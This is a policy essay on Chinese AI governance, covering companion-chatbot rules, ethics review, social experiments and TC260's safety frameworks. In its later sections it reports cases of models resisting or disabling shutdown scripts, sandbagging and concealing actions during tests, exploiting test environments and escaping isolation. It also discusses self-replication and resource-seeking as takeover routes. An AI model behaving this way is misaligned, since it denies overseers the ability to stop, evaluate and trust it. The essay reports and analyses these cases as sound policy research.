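Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft called for human operators to take over in extreme cases and banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final text omits both requirements and asks providers to give older users guidance and clear warnings. Human operators would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but without them a chatbot may have to manage a crisis it helped to cause.

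For minors, the CAC instead made its rules stricter. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's explicit consent, according to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025). The final rule bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even with parental consent. Children under 14 need parental consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors, move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and offer a way to complain. Guardians can receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

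A provider must assess the safety of its service at launch, after major changes and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the assessment report to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews such reports every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that the assessment has been done. If no higher law sets a penalty, fines are limited to the low caps for departmental rules, but in serious cases regulators can also order the company to stop the service.

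These duties are better suited to handling a crisis than a long-term habit. Someone who talks to a virtual partner for ninety minutes every evening will never see the two-hour reminder, even after ten years. If the provider notices signs of dependence, it only has to tell the user that the partner is an AI, and the user presumably knows that already.

The safety assessments could be more useful here, because they must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the chatbots. Provincial officials could compare these figures from year to year to see whether people were spending more time with chatbots. To find out whether the chatbots caused isolation or merely attracted lonely people, officials would also need data on friendships and family life from outside the companies. The ban for minors has the advantage that it can prevent harm even if nobody has measured it.

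The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticizes the measures for defining terms unclearly and identifying vulnerable users crudely. It calls on regulators to consider users' mental condition, separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, and require risk testing in advance. The measures partly meet these objections, since the emergency duties protect users of any age and providers already have to assess a service when they launch it. Testing users' mental condition would also make companies examine intimate conversations more closely, which would be hard to reconcile with their duty to protect privacy.

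The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Many of the students who confide in chatbots may be using a general assistant. It is unclear whether this makes the assistant an emotional service under the rule, or whether the provider can rely on the exemption for work and study tools.

Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who said that the measures aim to promote the sound development of companion chatbots. Article 6 encourages their use for keeping older people company and caring for children. If such use becomes normal, some of the dependence that regulators find in ten years will result from official policy.

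### Ethics committees

Ethics review can apply to an AI project before it becomes a product. In spring 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. The measures add to general rules on scientific ethics from 2023, available in English as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023).

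The new ethics measures look legally weaker than the chatbot rule. The CAC issued that rule as a numbered order, the usual form for a departmental rule. The Chinese text of the ethics measures reprinted by the Institute of Physics, CAS, has an ordinary joint document number and is dated 20 March 2026. The measures are therefore probably a lesser administrative document, which can't create penalties of its own. They refer to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for punishments.

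Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics review committee if their AI research involves sensitive ethical matters. Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, including scientists, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organization. The 2026 measures also call for experts in AI technology and its applications. At least five members must attend a full review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. An organization without a capable committee can hire an outside service center.

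Projects that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development must undergo review. The head of the project applies for the review, so much of the first judgment about whether a project is risky is left to the people who want to carry it out. The application describes the algorithm, the data, the expected users, the likely risks and a plan for emergencies. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must usually review an approved project again within a year, and it can suspend or end the work.

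Government-organized experts must also examine three kinds of project:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilize society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The 2023 rules listed the same three kinds of project in almost the same words, so the list has not grown despite more than two years of rapid progress in AI. The list doesn't mention employment or education, so a tutoring program that left students unable to write by themselves would probably be reviewed only by the developer's own committee. Even a listed project can skip expert review if it already goes through a filing or approval procedure that covers ethics.

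Several bodies check the ethics committees. Organizations must register them on a national platform and submit a report by 31 March each year. For listed projects, a panel of at least five outside experts can overrule a committee's approval. MIIT supervises AI ethics nationally, under the general coordination of the science ministry, and provincial departments supervise their own areas. Committee members who falsify documents or abuse their position can face penalties. But the 2023 rules make each organization primarily responsible for investigating its own violations.

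This system is closer to a research hospital's ethics board than to the regulation of medicines, which is the comparison Geopolitechs makes in its commentary. A drug company can't approve its own drug, but most AI projects need only the consent of a committee that their developer appoints and funds. Defenders of the system can fairly reply that no ministry could read every project plan, and that people inside the organization will hear about a danger earlier than officials would. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, see the measures as an advance on abstract principles because the measures set procedures that an organization can carry out and others can check.

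The purpose of the review is also open to dispute. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the committees' task as protecting human lives and the Party-led social order. The final criteria are broader and require committees to consider whether a system discriminates, exploits workers through algorithms, lets users control and intervene in it, and serves human well-being. Still, terms such as "public order" and "social consciousness" leave plenty of room for political judgment.

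Yearly checks give a committee repeated chances to notice a slow harm, but only in its own organization's projects. If a thousand harmless-looking assistants together weaken people's judgment, no single committee is likely to find the cause. MIIT announced a pilot program in May 2026 that could help. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the program will start in provinces with national AI pilot zones and includes a national network for monitoring ethical risks. The report cites emotional dependence as one reason for the program. The network could find patterns across many products if committees share what they learn and someone studies the combined results.

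### Social experiments

China's "AI social experiments" are, on paper, the tool best suited to addressing harm that develops slowly. Since 2019, the science ministry has asked cities with AI pilot zones to run them. In September 2021, the CAC and seven other departments named 92 national bases for experiments in governing an intelligent society. Ten are general, and 82 specialize in a field such as education, elderly care, health or community governance.

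Su Jun, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has been a leading advocate of the method. Researchers study an AI application in a real school, clinic or neighborhood, compare people who use it with similar people who don't, and follow both groups over time. In the imaginary county, they could test pupils' unaided writing in schools that use an AI writing assistant and in similar schools that don't. A widening gap in tests repeated every two years would reveal lost skills long before anyone complained.

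The number of bases doesn't show how many have done research of this quality. Xinhua's reports on the 2026 employment opinions and the ethics pilot mention no findings from the bases, although both policies deal with effects that the bases could study. This is weak evidence, since short news reports leave out a great deal. Local governments also have reasons to prefer good news, because a base that reports harm from its showcase project may embarrass the officials who applied to host it. Supporters can reply that the bases are useful even without rigorous measurement, because officials there learn how to run a new service before it spreads.

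A more basic problem is that an experiment needs people who don't use the technology, and few will be left if China meets its 2030 adoption target. Officials could keep a comparison group by introducing AI tutors or medical assistants district by district over several years, in random order. But they would have to measure people's unaided abilities before the rollout, and some districts would have to wait for services they are supposed to adopt quickly under the national plan.

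## Catastrophic risk in official documents

Chinese documents describe two kinds of AI catastrophe. In misuse for mass harm, a person or group wants to hurt a great many people, and AI gives them knowledge or skill they lack, such as how to engineer an epidemic. In a loss of control, an AI system does something people don't want and they can't correct it or switch it off, though they may have intended no harm. Officials can study a slow harm for years before they act, and China's social experiments are meant for that purpose, but they couldn't do the same with either of these catastrophes.

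### How catastrophes differ from accidents and ordinary attacks

Most AI failures are much smaller than catastrophes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists mistakes by self-driving cars and medical systems under ordinary risks to personal safety, property and economic stability, and lists phishing emails, password cracking and malicious code separately under cyberattacks. Such failures can kill people or close a hospital, but the damage usually stops when an operator withdraws the car or an engineer repairs the network. By contrast, an engineered disease would keep spreading after the police had arrested its maker, and an AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might keep running after its developer had deleted the original.

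The term "loss of control" does not reliably indicate this difference. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University, found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary treats it as the opposite of control and gives it two sides: a thing no longer behaves according to rules or human wishes, and people can no longer operate or manage it. A delivery robot that rolls into traffic has stopped following its rules, but its owner can still pick it up. With runaway AI, the owner would also have lost the ability to manage it.

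Chinese officials have used the term for at least four different things:

- In Framework 1.0, it describes a car or medical system that malfunctions after misuse or an outside attack.
- In Framework 2.0, it also describes weapons knowledge that the authorities can no longer contain.
- In the CAC's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, "operational loss of control" is a security risk listed with data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.
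- In all three Frameworks, TC260 also warns of AI that escapes human control altogether.

Anyone who simply counts how often the words appear will therefore overestimate official concern about runaway AI.

Cyberattacks are hard to classify. In Framework 1.0, TC260 puts everyday hacking among the risks in cyberspace, but it groups cyber weapons that can hit "a wide range of potential targets" with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The two differ in scale, and TC260 doesn't say how many targets a criminal tool must be able to hit to count as such a weapon.

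By Framework 3.0, TC260 also described attacks that no human had ordered, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. Such an incident would be both a cyberattack and a loss of control, because there would be no human attacker to deter or arrest.

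China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September 2026 that two advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer networks that China's essential services depend on, according to The Straits Times. His warning came the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. The harm he feared could be very large, but this is a more familiar kind of threat because it would come from foreign technology and wouldn't require any AI system to escape.

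### Three years of warnings about runaway AI

Over two years, TC260 went from describing runaway AI as a distant possibility to reporting some of its warning signs in existing models.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI | A future possibility, at the end of a list of ethical risks | A future possibility that could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Still a possible wider effect, but models' present flaws now include resisting users and hiding abilities |
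| Weapons and cyberattacks | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and cyber weapons | Weapons knowledge in training data and search tools | Autonomous cyber weapons, and agents that attack on their own initiative |
| Principles | Act on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights | A new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, now with a call to study shared guidelines on catastrophic risk |

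In the first edition, TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The official English version calls this a risk, while The Straits Times translates the Chinese more tentatively, as something that "could not be ruled out".

TC260 didn't explain how one step would lead to another, but the connection is fairly clear. A system with access to money and computing power could pay for more copies of itself. Switching off one copy would then achieve little, and people would find it harder to stop the system from gaining influence over things they depend on. Self-awareness fits least well in the list, because a program could do all of this without any inner experience.

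The warning came last in the risk catalogue, listed as an ethical risk after discrimination and changing views on work and childbearing. Its heading placed the danger "in the future". A company lawyer reading the document in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the warning required no action yet.

A year later, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to gather resources and copy itself. The addition matters a great deal for Chinese policy. Agile governance, with its small and frequent corrections, can work if abilities grow gradually, because a weak system that tries to escape will probably fail and give everyone a warning. But after a sudden leap, the first system to try might succeed.

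TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. In another commentary, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology called the material on extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0 and, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, said that it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer caution that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to later regulation. The commentaries do show how influential scholars understood the text, and the one on the CAC's website also shows what the agency was willing to publish.

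A new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first, and TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures would work only if somebody notices the danger in time and the system doesn't interfere with the switch.

Framework 3.0 contains evidence against the second assumption. In a box on unexpected autonomous behavior, TC260 cites industry reports of individual models that were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Other models recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favorable result. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems.

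TC260 doesn't name the models or the researchers. The shutdown case closely resembles 2025 experiments by the American group Palisade Research, in which an OpenAI model working through mathematics problems sometimes rewrote the script that would have switched it off. The break-ins resemble an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Chinese models have done similar things. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government testing environment in August.

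These reports don't establish that any model wanted to survive. A model trained to finish its work may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, and TC260 itself says that models break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. This explanation is more useful than the talk of self-awareness in 2024, because developers can test how a model reacts to obstacles, while there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. But a harmless motive wouldn't make the behavior safe, since a system that disables its off switch to finish a calculation is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive.

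Hidden abilities may be an even greater problem for regulators. A safety test is useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way during the test and afterwards. If a model can recognize a test and conceal a dangerous ability, a good result may not show that the model is safe. TC260 acknowledges that such behavior challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt AI systems.

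TC260 still classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it now classes obtaining resources without permission, deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions as inherent risks. In 2024, it described acquiring outside resources only as part of a future struggle for control. As with companion robots, the new classification makes it clearer who should act, in this case the model's developer.

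In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 suggests how a leap in intelligence might happen. It writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn and optimize by themselves and improve recursively. In recursive improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next version. Each round could be shorter than the last, leaving people less time to examine one system before the next arrived. TC260 gives no figures for how far this has gone. It asks readers to be alert to the possibility but does not ask companies to slow down.

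One of TC260's principles in 2024 was to take timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds risks to the survival and development of humanity. Framework 3.0 also uses the term "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险). TC260 wants China to "actively study" shared guidelines for dealing with it, but in that sentence TC260 doesn't define the term, set a date or specify who should write the guidelines.

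Runaway AI still takes up little of the document. In the Chinese text, the risk catalogue devotes about two pages to all derivative risks, including harm to society, culture and the environment, and about six to the risks of using AI. The countermeasures for derivative risks fill roughly one page, while an appendix on managing AI agents fills nine. Page counts are a crude measure, and some of the agent appendix may also help against a loss of control. But they suggest that the drafters had more to say about the agents companies are selling now than about runaway AI.

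The publicity for Framework 3.0 gave even less attention to catastrophe. The release notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) promises to keep AI safe and controllable but doesn't mention catastrophic risk or escape. It names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support center among the bodies that helped draft the framework. Officials from both appeared in a state television report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang Zhiwei of the CAC center wanted more routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the academy described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and official spot checks.

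Neither official discussed runaway AI in the television report. A short item can't show everything the drafters believe, and broadcasters may have chosen the least alarming material. But the report's practical message to companies was to test their products and know their responsibilities.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The Frameworks have covered the danger of weapons built with AI's help from the start. In 2024, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Western writers usually refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. TC260's list includes missiles instead of radiological weapons, such as conventional bombs packed with radioactive material.

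Framework 2.0 went further by explaining where the help might come from. China Daily reported TC260's observation that developers often train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and writes its answer from them. Extremists could use this combination to gather knowledge otherwise scattered across textbooks, scientific papers and websites. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training, which has both peaceful and military uses.

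As one remedy, TC260 told developers in both 2024 and 2025 to exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. But a model with a search tool can still find a document that its developer left out. Much of the knowledge is also hard to exclude without harming legitimate work, since the chemistry of nerve agents overlaps with that of pesticides.

Open-weight models add a further difficulty because anyone can run and alter them, and developers can't recall downloaded copies. TC260 warned in 2025 that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". In Framework 3.0, it notes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers can't repair every copy at once. It also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. China's leading developers publish many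 of their best models, which may help explain why TC260 criticizes both kinds.

Someone who wants to spread a disease needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and may fail at any stage. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's answer would lead directly to mass death, but it is less reassuring when a system can correct a user's mistakes over many weeks. TC260 mentions know-how as well as designing, making and using weapons, so its concern evidently extends beyond leaked instructions.

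Other parts of the Chinese state have said less about the subject. The government's main public statement on arms control, a white paper from November 2025, discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter by the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI. The white paper didn't address AI's role in nuclear, biological or radiological weapons, or in cyberattacks. TC260, an advisory body for cybersecurity standards, had covered most of these two months earlier.

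Biology has since received more attention. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in the headline of a brief that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

Concordia AI also describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The report accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but considered this unlikely to happen soon. Ranking risks by likelihood is sensible when resources are short, but it works less well for a danger that might arrive suddenly, because the likelihood could rise faster than officials can prepare. The report also predates TC260's list of models that had resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities, and that list is a reason to reconsider the ranking.

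### What the top leaders have said

Party leaders use much more general language than TC260. The July 2024 resolution's sentence on supervising AI *anquan* contains nothing about catastrophe, but its position gives a clue to its meaning. The Central Committee put it in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. In the same sentence, the Committee calls for stronger cybersecurity institutions. Generative AI appears separately, in a passage on managing online content.

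The leadership therefore seems to have understood AI *anquan* as more than the control of forbidden speech. It listed AI among hazards that can injure large numbers of people. But the list also includes bad medicine, factory explosions and epidemics, so the Central Committee could have been thinking of unsafe products rather than machines beyond human control.

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party leaders, held a study session on AI in April 2025. At these sessions, an expert usually lectures, and Xi Jinping then gives his own view. This time, Xi said that AI brought risks and challenges that China had never faced. He called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

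Xi had already used those three adjectives at the Politburo's previous study session on AI, in October 2018, long before ChatGPT. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" (可控) also often describes technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. The call for monitoring, warning and emergency systems is better evidence of a change in 2025, because officials would have to build them. But those systems would be equally useful against a wave of AI-assisted fraud.

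Xi was more explicit at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, put four questions to the audience:

- How should people get along with thinking machines?
- How can they ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance adapt to the ethical challenges of technology?
- How can everyone benefit from AI when the gap between countries keeps widening?

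The questions are broad enough to cover both a chatbot used by a lonely teenager and an AI system that runs a power grid. Only the first two relate closely to loss of control, and neither mentions it explicitly. Xi was more direct in his answers. He asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and near the end he called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control".

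The phrase about human control was already in use in September 2021, when a committee under the science ministry included the same Chinese words in its ethical norms for AI. The norms listed it after a person's right to refuse an AI service, to leave a conversation with an AI and to stop a system at any time, so human control there was largely a matter of consumer choice. By 2026, Xi was using the phrase together with emergency response and the prevention of malicious use, which gives it a more serious meaning.

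TC260 and Xi appear to have borrowed from each other. In his Shanghai speech, Xi warned of "inherent and secondary risks", which are two of TC260's three risk classes. He also spoke of preventing loss of control in words similar to a principle TC260 had adopted ten months earlier. Two months after the speech, TC260 repeated his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost exactly. It also said it had written Framework 3.0 partly to find the right answers to his four questions.

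Xi's public remarks about loss of control give the concern more political weight than it had in 2024, and officials can now raise it without seeming alarmist. When Chinese agencies repeat his remarks, this is weaker evidence that they share the concern, because they routinely quote Xi to show loyalty. Better evidence would be a decision that set back the government's other goals, such as delaying an important model because of a dangerous test result.

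The speech announced nothing of that kind. Xi's new promises were 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars for developing countries, six regional centers for cooperation on AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In the passage on human control, he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese criticism of American technology restrictions. Listeners could take the passage as a warning about losing control of AI, a complaint about chip controls, or both.

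Foreign readers have tended to focus on Xi's mention of loss of control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American organization that campaigns against building superintelligence, says Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair inference, since calling for measures against loss of control implies that it could happen. But Xi didn't describe an escape or say how likely one was. MIRI's quotation also joins parts of two sentences, leaving out his demand that AI develop for the good of humanity and that its oversight be precise and effective. The full passage is a general call for good governance that mentions loss of control at the end.

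Beijing may also have been undecided. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Xi's speech two months later confirmed that AI safety had become a higher priority, but he didn't say how much growth he would give up for it.

### Innovation still comes first

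In Framework 3.0, TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), despite two years of increasingly serious warnings. In the same long sentence, it calls for studying guidelines on catastrophic risk. The Chinese text of Framework 1.0 used the same four characters, but the official English version has the milder "Prioritize the innovative development of AI".

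China's leaders have a reason beyond profit for putting innovation first. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. If they are right, the country can develop AI quickly and deal with its dangers along the way, with little loss of safety. In his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that "gallops with both speed and stability". Law scholar Wen Yuheng similarly told China Daily that attention to safety doesn't stifle innovation, and that innovation without such attention could become destructive.

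TC260 also treats falling behind as a danger. The first and third Frameworks both list foreign restrictions that cut off supplies of chips, software and tools among the inherent risks of AI. Slower progress could make China more dependent on foreign suppliers. An official who takes this seriously may believe that pausing development would reduce one *anquan* risk but worsen another.

Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. They also thought the technical detail in Framework 2.0 might be adding substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic. Framework 3.0 supports both judgments, since it contains better evidence of danger and keeps the same order of priorities.

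Even with that order, innovation could be the goal and safety a limit on how anyone may pursue it. The same sentence makes preventing risk the "starting point" and the ultimate purpose of governance, and TC260's first principle is that officials should hold the *anquan* bottom line.

Airline engineers know which cracks should ground a plane, but the principles don't specify which test results are serious enough to stop an AI project. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its new model is unexpectedly good at designing viruses and sometimes seems to hide this skill in tests. Under the first principle, officials should give the company room to make and correct mistakes, but they should also act promptly on a risk to human survival.

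## Whether "loss of control" means what AI safety researchers mean

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a fairly specific danger. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's description of it to the US Senate in 2023. In his account, developers give an AI system a goal that includes or implies keeping itself running, but the goal is slightly wrong and the system is powerful enough to exploit the error. Researchers use "misalignment" for the gap between what a system pursues and what people want. A misaligned system leads to a loss of control only if it is also capable, because people can switch off a weak one.

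China's government accepted a version of this idea in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI. The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Because a government may sign a joint text for many reasons, the signature doesn't show what Chinese officials mean by "control" in their own documents.

### Five meanings of control

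"Controllable" (可控) has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati points out that the term may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chinese writers also use the language of control to mean preserving people's own judgment, as in the July 2026 *Qiushi* essay, or being able to correct or stop a machine.

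| Kind of control | What officials want | What losing it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Political | AI output that stays within the Party's limits | A chatbot spreads forbidden opinions |
| Cybersecurity | Systems and data that outsiders can't reach | A hacker takes over an AI agent |
| Technological independence | Chips, software and models that China can supply itself | A foreign government cuts off a supplier |
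| Human judgment | People who can still decide for themselves | Officials approve whatever the machine proposes |
| Correction and shutdown | Systems that operators can change or stop | A model disables its off switch |

A system can be under control in four of these ways and out of control in the fifth. Suppose a state-owned bank runs an AI agent on Chinese chips. The agent avoids forbidden topics and is secure against hackers, and staff could still do its work by hand. If the agent rewrites its shutdown script to finish a task, the bank has lost control in the sense that worries Bengio. A second bank might use an American model that stops whenever anyone asks. The model itself poses no danger to the bank, but the supplier could withdraw the service at any time.

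The remedies differ too. A domestic chip protects against an export ban but not against a misaligned model that runs on it. Monitoring software designed to detect hacked agents, however, might also detect an agent that breaks the rules by itself.

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, looks more precise than "controllable". Arcesati thinks Xi probably used it in his Shanghai speech to mean AI systems that misbehave. She knows of no earlier time he applied it specifically to AI, although he had raised the same danger in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies.

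State media gave the term a wider meaning. Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a commentary on the part about safety. Its reporters began with machines that "think autonomously", but the harms they listed were biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and information cocoons, in which people see only what suits their existing tastes. As examples of how China keeps AI under human control, they cited the amended Cybersecurity Law and the rules on synthetic media and generative AI. A provincial official who learned about Xi's speech from this commentary would probably pay more attention to content and data than to whether AI systems can be shut down.

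### The case that leaders share the scientists' fear

Some readers take Xi's warning at face value. They argue that China's leaders have probably come to share, at least in part, eminent Chinese scientists' fear of misaligned AI. These scientists have access to the leadership, and official language has moved towards theirs since 2021.

The scientists almost certainly mean what AI safety researchers mean. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. In April 2026, he said on a panel with the US senator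 Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep such a system safe enough. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control".

They are also well connected. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi and that Xue is an important outside adviser to the State Council. Xue also chaired the committee whose 2021 ethical norms already contained Xi's phrase about AI being always under human control. This is the most direct link between the scientists and Xi's language. But the norms used the phrase alongside users' rights to refuse or leave an AI service, so Xi's use of it doesn't show that he fears AI escaping human control.

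Their circle also founded the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the AI researcher Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panelists to support the idea of a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

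The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security center at Tsinghua, introduced it publicly. She said it had government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

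In the English text presented at the launch, CnAISDA called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is close to what Western safety researchers ask for. The Chinese version is weaker on one point, because it calls for early warnings but doesn't mention thresholds, which would require someone to decide in advance how much danger is too much.

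MIRI's July 2026 collection offers more evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, although the quality of that evidence varies. The best official example is from July 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang was clearly talking about stopping a machine. MIRI also quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang on reckless competition between countries and Premier Li Qiang on the need for a global framework, but neither quotation mentions AI that resists its operators.

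The most alarming statements in the collection come from Zeng and Yao, who don't speak for the government. MIRI also chose statements that showed a desire to coordinate, so the collection doesn't show how common such views are among officials. (The collection also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months late.) Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their survey has a similar limit, because they searched for statements that recognized extreme risks and didn't try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are.

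The weakest step in the argument is the one from access to persuasion. The Party's 2024 resolution called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, but officials explaining that sentence did not agree on which dangers it covered. The official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province, writing in People's Daily, connected the same goal with research on "frontier safety technology" and with keeping general-purpose models controllable.

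Arcesati also finds it unclear from the speech or other policy signals whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. The best clue she sees is Xi's reference to "inherent" risks, which might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. On this evidence, the scientists have brought their concern into official circles and perhaps supplied some of the vocabulary, but it is uncertain how far they have convinced Xi.

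### Safety language as diplomacy

In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offers another explanation for the change. Lu recalls that when Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, as a distant problem. Now Chinese models are approaching the frontier and Beijing wants to lead. A credible leader has to engage with dangers that other countries care about, so Xi has reason to speak about loss of control whether or not it worries him. Speaking about it has also committed China to little so far, since the country still places only modest requirements on foundation models. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

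CnAISDA's design fits this explanation well. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA also didn't seem set up to test Chinese models, although some of its member institutions do so. Its website was only in English, and its name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

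In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) presents China's experience as a lesson in balancing progress with safety. She also complains that some countries are trying to shut down platforms for cooperation. A diplomat could make both points without believing that AI might escape human control.

The timing supports Lu's case less than it seems to, because a country has little reason to fear its own models while they are weak. Singer and colleagues point out that a new danger could now arise first in a Chinese laboratory, and China's leaders would have to deal with it themselves. Better models would therefore make both sincere worry and diplomatic ambition more likely at about the same time.

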